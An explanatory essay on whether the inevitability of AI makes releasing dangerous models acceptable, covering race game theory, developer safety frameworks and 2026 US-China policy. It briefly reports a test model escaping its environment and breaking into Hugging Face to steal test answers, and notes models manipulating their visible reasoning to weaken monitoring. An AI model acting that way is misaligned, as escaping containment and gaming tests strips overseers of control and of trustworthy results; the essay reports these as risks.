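# Does the Inevitability of AI Justify Accepting the Release of Dangerous Models?

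## The argument that AI releases cannot be stopped

The inevitability argument concerns powerful AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its proponents predict that competition between companies and countries, together with the spread of know-how, will put dangerous models into public hands whatever any one developer or government does. They conclude that society should accept the releases and put its effort into coping with them, though someone can believe the prediction and still reject that conclusion.

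In June 2026 a group of security professionals asked the US government to lift the export-control directive that had led Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension lasted three weeks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The group argued, as reported in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that other leading models already had the ability that worried officials, so the directive took good tools away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. A writer for The Next Web later summarized the argument, saying that a restriction leaves the capability in the world and "removes it from the people who follow the rules".

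A Semafor columnist made the July version of the argument a week after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The columnist was unimpressed by Kimi, which was well behind the best American models at finding security flaws, and doubted that the Chinese open models of that month could do much damage. But the columnist thought later ones might, since anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. A ban "may sound ideal, but enforcing it is futile", the columnist wrote, recommending instead that we prepare for a world in which powerful models are free to download and run without guardrails. The columnist gave no argument for why enforcement would be futile. If the dangerous models have not arrived yet, there is time to prepare for them, and there may also be time to prevent their release.

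### Kinds of release and the harms at issue

A release makes a model available to people outside the company that built it, usually as a paid service. Customers send requests over the internet to a model whose inner workings stay with the developer, who can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or switch the model off. Semafor's columnist mentions one such filter, which gives a less powerful model to users who ask Fable even a simple question about biology.

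In a restricted release, the developer limits access to chosen users or uses, usually before a wider release. Before the June suspension, only vetted members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme could use Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter supporting such releases whose signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

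The foreseeable harms are cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of control. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) expects hacking by AI systems to become more common as they get better at solving problems on their own, even without a major breakthrough. In a July statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to stop it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Both Lost Control of Their AI in July*, the blogger Rachelandthecity (2026) describes how a model that OpenAI was testing with its guardrails off escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the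 main site for publishing open models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had not released that model, so limits on release would not have prevented the incident.

### The argument step by step

Stated in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Competitive pressure drives developers to release powerful models.
2. If one developer abstains, another soon releases a model with the same capability.
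3. A developer that abstains therefore prevents little harm.
4. Nobody has a duty to make a futile sacrifice.
5. So society should accept releases and spend its effort on adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm a capability does once it is widely available.

Amodei plainly states the argument's factual premises in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026. He writes that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if one company doesn't build it, others will build it "nearly as fast". But he is writing about building models, and a company can build a model without releasing it.

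The argument has gaps even if competition is as fierce as he describes. One is that abstaining can prevent substantial harm even when another developer soon follows. Suppose a capability does harm at a rate of *h* per month once attackers have it, and abstention delays that by *d* months. Abstention then averts roughly *h* × *d*, which is small only if the delay is very short or the monthly harm is modest. How much harm a delay prevents also depends on who has the model in the meantime. Defenders who get it first can permanently prevent some of the harm, whereas if the developer simply shelves the model, the delay may only postpone it. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while Anthropic was keeping the model from the general public.

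The moral premise is also too loose, because it covers only sacrifices that achieve nothing, while the factual premises establish at most that abstaining from release achieves little. When the potential harm is a pandemic, even a small reduction in its probability can be worth a great deal.

The biggest gap in the argument is that everything up to the moral premise concerns a single developer deciding alone, while the conclusion concerns society, which includes governments that can bind every developer in a country at once. It may well be pointless for one company to hold back while its rivals carry on, but it does not follow that a rule for all of them would be pointless too. Amodei sees this and adds a second premise, that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by decree, authoritarian countries would keep going. He knows of no enforcement mechanism that could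 make them stop. So the argument needs replaceability (the degree to which another actor would do the same thing if this one did not) to be high both among companies and among states, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Amodei does not draw the full conclusion. He proposes to deny autocracies the chips and chipmaking equipment they need, which he thinks would slow them by a few years. Democracies could then use that lead to build more carefully, while industry standards and regulation govern the race among their own companies. He calls this a slight moderation, but it is still a form of restraint, and it makes sense only if a delay of a few years is worth having.

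### What "it is coming anyway" can mean

People who say that dangerous models are coming regardless may be making any of four claims, and they often slide from one to another.

- *The capability will exist some day.* Amodei makes this claim when he writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor. It has no date and names no developer.
- *Someone will release it soon.* This needs evidence about rivals: how far behind they are, whether they are catching up, and whether they would give outsiders access to what they build. A state might not. Amodei points out in the July statement that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and hands only to its army and security ministry.
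- *This developer will release this model.* For outsiders this is a forecast. For the developer it is a decision, and a company that cites it as a fact about the world is citing its own plans.
- *The release will take this form, with these safeguards.* Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public behind guardrails so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. It could have drawn the line elsewhere.

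Each claim on the list is at least as likely as the one after it. If a developer releases a model in a particular form, then it has released the model, someone has released it, and the capability exists. None of these inferences runs backwards. In symbols, with the claims in the order listed:

P(exists some day) ≥ P(someone releases soon) ≥ P(this developer releases) ≥ P(released in this form)

A person could consistently assign a probability of 99% to the first claim and 20% to the last. The best evidence tends to be for the first two, but regulators and company boards usually have to decide about the last two.

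The June letter shows how evidence for a weak claim ends up supporting a strong one. According to Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who led the group, the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a software flaw is real and exploitable. The signatories answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could do the same. If they were right, that is very strong evidence for the weak claim that others release this ability too, since several already had.

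The directive covered two models, however, and SC Media reported that the group asked the government to lift it for both. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains, in which the AI carries out an intrusion from start to finish. Kimi 2.7 can write a proof of concept, but that is not evidence of how soon a rival would offer full attack chains. The signatories nevertheless wrote that the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". There may be a good case for returning Mythos to vetted defenders, but it would depend on who those users are and what they do with the model, not on the wide availability of a weaker ability.

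Amodei agrees with Semafor's columnist that bans on open-weight models are not a useful measure, because a ban on use by American businesses would miss bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His objection is to one kind of rule, and he also calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's participation, which may be possible because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too. One crux is whether a government that nobody can persuade to stop could still be persuaded to test. A country gives up much less by testing than by stopping, so his position is coherent, if optimistic.

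### What "accept" can mean

The conclusion, like the forecast, is ambiguous. Accepting a release may mean not blaming the developer for it. It may mean judging the release morally permissible, which is a stronger claim, because people sometimes think an act is wrong but don't blame the person who did it under pressure. It may also mean giving up on prevention and putting the effort elsewhere, or simply being calm about what is coming.

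A person can accept AI in one sense without accepting it in others. Rachelandthecity has given up on prevention because open models are already on hard drives all over the world, but does not understand why anyone thought it wise to give them away and is plainly not calm about the result. Semafor's columnist, who thinks a ban may sound ideal, also accepts open models only in the sense of not trying to ban them, and is hardly applauding their release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is still building the technology, so he presumably thinks this is permissible, but in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) describes himself as deeply afraid. A legislator could also believe that no company deserves blame for following its competitors and still vote for a law that stops all of them.

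The five steps do not support all four senses equally. The premise about futile sacrifice bears on blame, and perhaps on permissibility, for a developer acting alone. Giving up on prevention requires a different premise, that no available measure by anyone would do enough good to outweigh its drawbacks. The argument does not bear on calm, because a person can be distressed by something unavoidable or work calmly to prevent something avoidable.

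### Who holds the view and who rejects it

Security professionals tend to hold a narrow version of the argument, about particular models and restrictions. The June letter, which roughly 100 people eventually signed, had signatories including Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software-security company Veracode, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. Their reason is the balance between attack and defence. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models, or earlier ones almost as powerful. This is a sensible planning assumption for a security team, but it is less useful to a regulator, who needs an estimate of what attackers actually have.

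Advocates of open weights stress that nobody can undo past releases. A contributor to Tech Policy Press notes that Hugging Face hosts two million open models, many small enough to run on a laptop, and concludes that there is "no single kill switch to throw". That is true of the models already released, but it does not settle whether a developer must publish the next, more capable one. The companies behind the July letter warn that premature restrictions on open models could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, which implies that rules can have some effect on what developers release and where.

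US officials are divided over powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) names David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, as a critic of the two companies' warnings about them. Other officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and the Commerce Department had just shown with Fable 5 that it could take a model off the market.

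Clark sees no technical obstacles ahead for AI "as long as we give it the resources it needs", but whether to supply those resources is a human choice. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a July 28 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark and Amodei both signed it, Amodei half a year after calling a substantial slowdown untenable. He may have changed his mind, or he may regard such tools as part of the slight moderation he had already proposed. In either case, people who thought nobody could influence the pace would have little reason to ask for tools to control it.

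In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits rejects the view outright, calling it the latest case of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a path that human choices hardly alter. His counterexample is the smartphone, which seemed a permanent part of life until American school districts began to ban it. This example shows more about the use of a technology than about its release, because a school can keep phones out of a classroom without affecting what Apple sells. His doubts about AI's economic value rest on reporting from mid-2024 and are now less convincing. His advice to look at who profits from a claim of inevitability holds up better, though it applies to every side. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Axios observes that companies with closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones.

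Some writers accept part of the forecast but look for places where control still works. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Khawam grants that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), August accepts that slowing the race may be impossible but sees a path to oversight that doesn't depend on the industry's permission.

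The most demanding critics want to stop frontier development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were still recruiting people to fight it. If they are right, the advice to adapt is useless, because nobody would be left to adapt. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), a LessWrong contributor who works for a company that serves open-weight models, calls for a law against further frontier development but sees no need to ban open weights. Rachelandthecity had argued that a pause would achieve nothing because people can keep training the models they have already downloaded. danielms replies, in effect, that they couldn't continue frontier research because it takes enormous computing power and the leading companies' internal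 models are far ahead of anything available for download.

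## How competition pushes developers to release

A company can sincerely want nobody to release dangerous models and still release one itself. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this can happen. It also helps distinguish two situations that look alike from outside: one in which every developer gains by releasing when the others hold back, and one in which they would all hold back if they trusted each other to do the same.

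### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have each finished a dangerous model and must decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Each cell gives the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second holds back | Second releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
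| **First releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second developer holds back, the first gets 4 by releasing and only 3 by holding back. If the second releases, the first gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding back, so releasing is better in either case. The second developer faces the same choice, so both release and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each does better by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

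These payoffs leave out the danger. Suppose that any release causes harm that lowers each developer's payoff by 1.5, and that a second release causes no further harm.

| | Second holds back | Second releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First holds back** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **First releases** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If its rival holds back, a developer now does better by holding back too (3 against 2.5). If its rival releases, it still does better by releasing (0.5 against −0.5), because the harm happens anyway. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The remaining problem is that each developer has to trust the other to hold back.

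If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its average payoff is 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) from holding back and 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) from releasing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. For any shared harm *H* greater than 1, the condition is *p* > 1/*H*, so developers need less trust in each other when the harm is worse. They need more trust in each rival when there are more rivals, if a single release is enough to do the damage. For example, if each of four rivals independently holds back with probability 90%, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below the two-thirds required.

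Which table is closer to reality depends largely on how much of the harm falls on the developer. A pandemic would hit the company's own staff and customers, while a wave of attacks on hospitals would mostly hurt other people. Unless the law makes the developer pay for that harm, a company that cares only about its own results could be in the first game even when the harm to society is enormous.

A developer's best choice also depends on whether a second release does extra harm. In the second table it does none, which is what the inevitability argument assumes. If the extra harm lowers the payoff of the developer releasing second by more than 1, holding back becomes the best choice even when a rival has already released.

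Finally, the gain from releasing may be much larger than in the tables. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, with Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. New models help them win over software developers before the sale.

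If a regulator imposes a penalty of slightly more than 1 for each release, holding back is the better choice in both games, whatever the other developer does. Both developers then hold back, even if they trust each other no more than before, so neither incurs the penalty.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The participants were not running AI companies, but if developers are at all similar, reassuring them about their rivals should make them more careful.

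### The race to the precipice

Real developers can also get to market sooner by testing less. The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about this choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

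A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can have a high *e* without hating its rivals, if it believes they would misuse the technology.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the probability of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

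*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level the runner-up doesn't find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

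| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams, extra enmity and more information all raise the risk in every column. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to gamble. But more teams can make the race slightly safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

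The formula for a known lead also provides the best theoretical case for staying ahead. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States compete fiercely for a healthy lead, some of which it could then use for safety work. In the model, a leader with Δ of at least *e* takes no risk. But that leader understands the danger and automatically uses its lead for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that the Trump administration wants dominance and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent AI would share human aims. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a war to prevent an American monopoly.

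The percentages in the table follow from a model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, in which each added bit of safety slows a team by the same amount and the teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. They leave out regulators and lawsuits, though they mention that the teams might agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium. The single-winner assumption fits the release of ordinary AI products worst, because several companies sell rival models at the same time and replace them every few months.

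Later models change these assumptions and produce more mixed results. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers compete over many rounds, and a careless developer moves faster but bears the risk of disaster itself, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team's disaster ruins everyone's payoff. A developer that would suffer alone has more reason to be careful, and one that takes the risk anyway does not necessarily make society worse off.

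*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) comes closer to product releases. Developers earn money in every round and share the market in proportion to their speed, but a developer that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60% of the market instead of half. Ignoring what the precautions cost, a one-in-six chance of exposure cancels that gain. So competition can reward caution if customers can recognise it. That seems realistic for a model that leaks its users' data, but less so for one that helps a terrorist, whose victims are mostly not the developer's customers.

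Another way to make the race safer is to give the losers a share of the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a commitment to Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race. A firm that will share in its rival's profits has less to fear from losing, which should lower its enmity.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research, even if no developer cuts corners. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, if developers replace each model twice as quickly, safety researchers can use each one for only half as long, so they will have made less progress by the time the next level of capability arrives.

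Experts take competitive pressure seriously, but they don't seem to think it is beyond anyone's control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics, defined as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the probability that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. These estimates are opinions, and the experts may overestimate what mitigation can do.

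### Rivals in the companies' own rules

The leading developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs, and these frameworks include provisions about competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

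Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar provision. Anthropic argued that it would add little to a risk that a careless rival had already created. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations to the industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them.

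These provisions write the best reply to a rival's release into company policy. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage. Two companies with that clause could not lower each other's standards, because neither may drop to the other's level. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own, and the least careful developer would then set safety levels for everyone.

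Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and that its framework requires this when the safety risk is unacceptable. This is a real commitment, but a company that measures risk against what its rivals have already released will accept more risk as those rivals release more dangerous models.

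### The calls for restraint in September 2026

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explained in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development, because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He stresses that this does not mean he thinks greatly accelerating the research is "the right collective action". The first table shows a similar trap, in which each developer's best choice is to release, but the result is worse for both.

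Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. This is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it out. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. If shared standards were mandatory, companies would also have much less reason for clauses about careless rivals.

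He also says the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Defenders do need good tools if attackers will have them, so the argument isn't quite circular. But it depends on other developers continuing, so an agreement that stopped them would weaken it considerably.

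Meanwhile, OpenAI had kept up its pace, apart from a partial pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in. Kahn reports that three days before the essay appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. It had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

Within days of the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible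 competitors. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade.

If Coxon is right about Anthropic, money is only part of the problem. A developer that thinks it is the most responsible has a reason to race even if it would forgo the profits, and several developers can believe this about themselves at once, though at most one can be right. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

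The Trump administration rejected restraint. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a government that means this literally has an enmity of at least 1, the level at which the race is most dangerous. Refusing to pause is easier to defend if the chance of losing control of AI is tiny, so much of the disagreement with Pachocki and Hubinger is about how large that chance is.

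Vice President JD Vance raised a different objection, telling Americans not to be scared and calling the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

### A trap or a message?

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, doubts that AI companies want regulation, whereas Vance suspects them of wanting it for their own ends. Axios reports that Bores wrote that tech companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts.

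OpenAI's stated position had changed by 9 September. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules and supports independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. He wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, even if capabilities then advance more slowly. He also endorses four California bills and says OpenAI now supports some measures it had not endorsed before.

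OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the four California bills, however. The legislature had already passed them. One sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another regulates AI auditors. The third protects young users of companion chatbots, and the fourth makes companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards. All four may be useful, but as Lehane describes them, none would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous frontier model.

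A developer that would rather hold back but releases models because of competition can be expected to support specific rules that bind everyone, even expensive ones that take effect soon. A developer that is only managing its image can be expected to support rules in general but oppose most specific ones. OpenAI has done some of both. A developer can also have both motives, because even one that would hold back if its rivals did would want rules that restrict them while burdening itself as little as possible, and would presumably lobby for those.

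Individual employees are easier to believe. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. This is strong evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a bill that delayed its next model.

Whether developers sincerely want such a rule matters less than it may seem, because the penalty makes holding back the best choice even for those that fought the rule. If Bores is right, the companies' lobbying makes such a rule harder to pass. That would be a serious political obstacle, but legislators can overcome it, and a release that depends on lobbying to block the rule is hardly inevitable.

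### Would China slow down?

American law can bind American companies but not Chinese developers working in China, so the argument for racing tends to rest on China. Bessent's claim that the Chinese "won't pause" could mean that China would not pause alone, that it would continue after the United States had stopped, or that it would refuse or break an agreement that both sides could verify. The first is very likely true, and just as true of the United States. Whether a joint rule could work depends on the third, which has the least evidence because the two governments were not close to negotiating such an agreement when Bessent spoke.

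Chinese officials' statements that month do not sound encouraging. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's latest essay, which had proposed a slowdown. But Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. A government can reject that package without opposing restraint itself. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that experts quoted by the Chinese newspaper Global Times think Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China.

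Chinese officials could also make Bessent's argument in reverse. On the day of Guo's remarks, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Each government could cite the other's refusal as a reason for its own. This is the bad outcome of the trust game, though to the two governments it looks much like the prisoner's dilemma.

Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing at all. They argue that, at least in public, it is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has let Nvidia ship advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They do not claim that this will last, and they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting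 that it already is. Their argument is stronger against the idea of a Chinese crash programme for superintelligence than against the ordinary worry that Chinese companies will keep improving their models and releasing them.

China has been willing to discuss AI with the US. Guo confirmed in May that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Bessent, who was discussing guardrails with Chinese officials at the time, attributed Beijing's interest to America's lead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In late September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for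 handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…*).

Talks and a channel for incidents do not limit what anyone builds or releases. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA, thought before the September meeting that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that an agreement was a long way off. The two sides had not yet agreed on which models to test or how to test them. Rendall and colleagues consider verification a key difficulty for any treaty on superintelligence. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If so, an agreement might delay superintelligence for years but not stop it permanently.

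For releases in particular, Chinese companies may be a bigger obstacle than Chinese diplomats. They have focused on cheap open-weight models, and some of the people who build them see this as a matter of principle. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September that frontier intelligence should be open and inexpensive for everyone, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could not be trusted to make it so. Coxon found the mirror image of this belief at Anthropic. Liu was not stating company policy, and Beijing may not want its companies to publish everything they build. In the same week, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called AI a direct threat to the Communist Party's control and urged more government oversight of it. Unless Beijing acts on that worry, American restraint will keep a capability from the public only until Chinese open-weight developers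 catch up.

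## How long a withheld capability stays out of reach

Other developers can catch up in five main ways, and a release speeds up only some of them.

- *Independent training.* A rival does its own research and trains its own model. It would do most of this anyway, although someone else's release shows it what is possible and what customers will pay for.
- *Published methods.* Researchers explain how they built a model, and others follow the recipe. A developer can publish the recipe without the model, or the model without the recipe. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, planned to publish a research paper along with K3's weights, as Clark reported in *Import AI 465*.
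- *Cheaper training.* Developers learn to get the same ability out of less computing power. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 the following January. Epoch's estimates imply that Moonshot used about a eleventh as much computation, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Training gets cheaper whether or not anyone releases a particular model.
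- *Distillation.* A developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It needs access to those outputs, so even a paid service with safeguards speeds this up.
- *Theft.* A thief copies the weights from the developer's servers. Withholding a model doesn't rule this out.

Publishing the weights gives the finished capability to anyone who downloads them, so nobody has to catch up or steal anything. It also gives other developers a starting point for their next model.

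### The time bought by withholding

The time gained by withholding a model is how much later a comparable unguarded model appears than it would if the developer released theirs. An unguarded model gives dangerous help to anyone who wants it. Open-weight models count because users can remove their safeguards, and so do paid services whose safeguards are easy to get round.

OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released smaller versions in stages instead. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published their own copy of the full version, which they had built from OpenAI's description with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the weights had delayed the appearance of an unguarded full version by 189 days, so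 the delay *d* was about six months. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The monthly harm *h* that the delay postponed was therefore probably close to zero.

How much time withholding a model gains depends on whether the alternative is publishing its weights or selling access through a guarded service. Suppose rivals would publish a comparable open-weight model ten months after the first developer finishes its own, or seven months after if they can distil from a paid service. Withholding then keeps the capability out of reach for ten months longer than publishing the weights at once, but only three months longer than selling the guarded service. If attackers break the service's safeguards on the first day, the difference is ten months in both cases.

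Researchers measure the capability gap, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. In the example, if the developer sells the guarded service, researchers will measure a gap of seven months, which is neither of the two answers. Nobody can observe both dates in the definition, because the developer either releases the model or doesn't. The gap is still the best evidence there is, but inferring the time bought from it takes some argument.

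### How far behind the open models are

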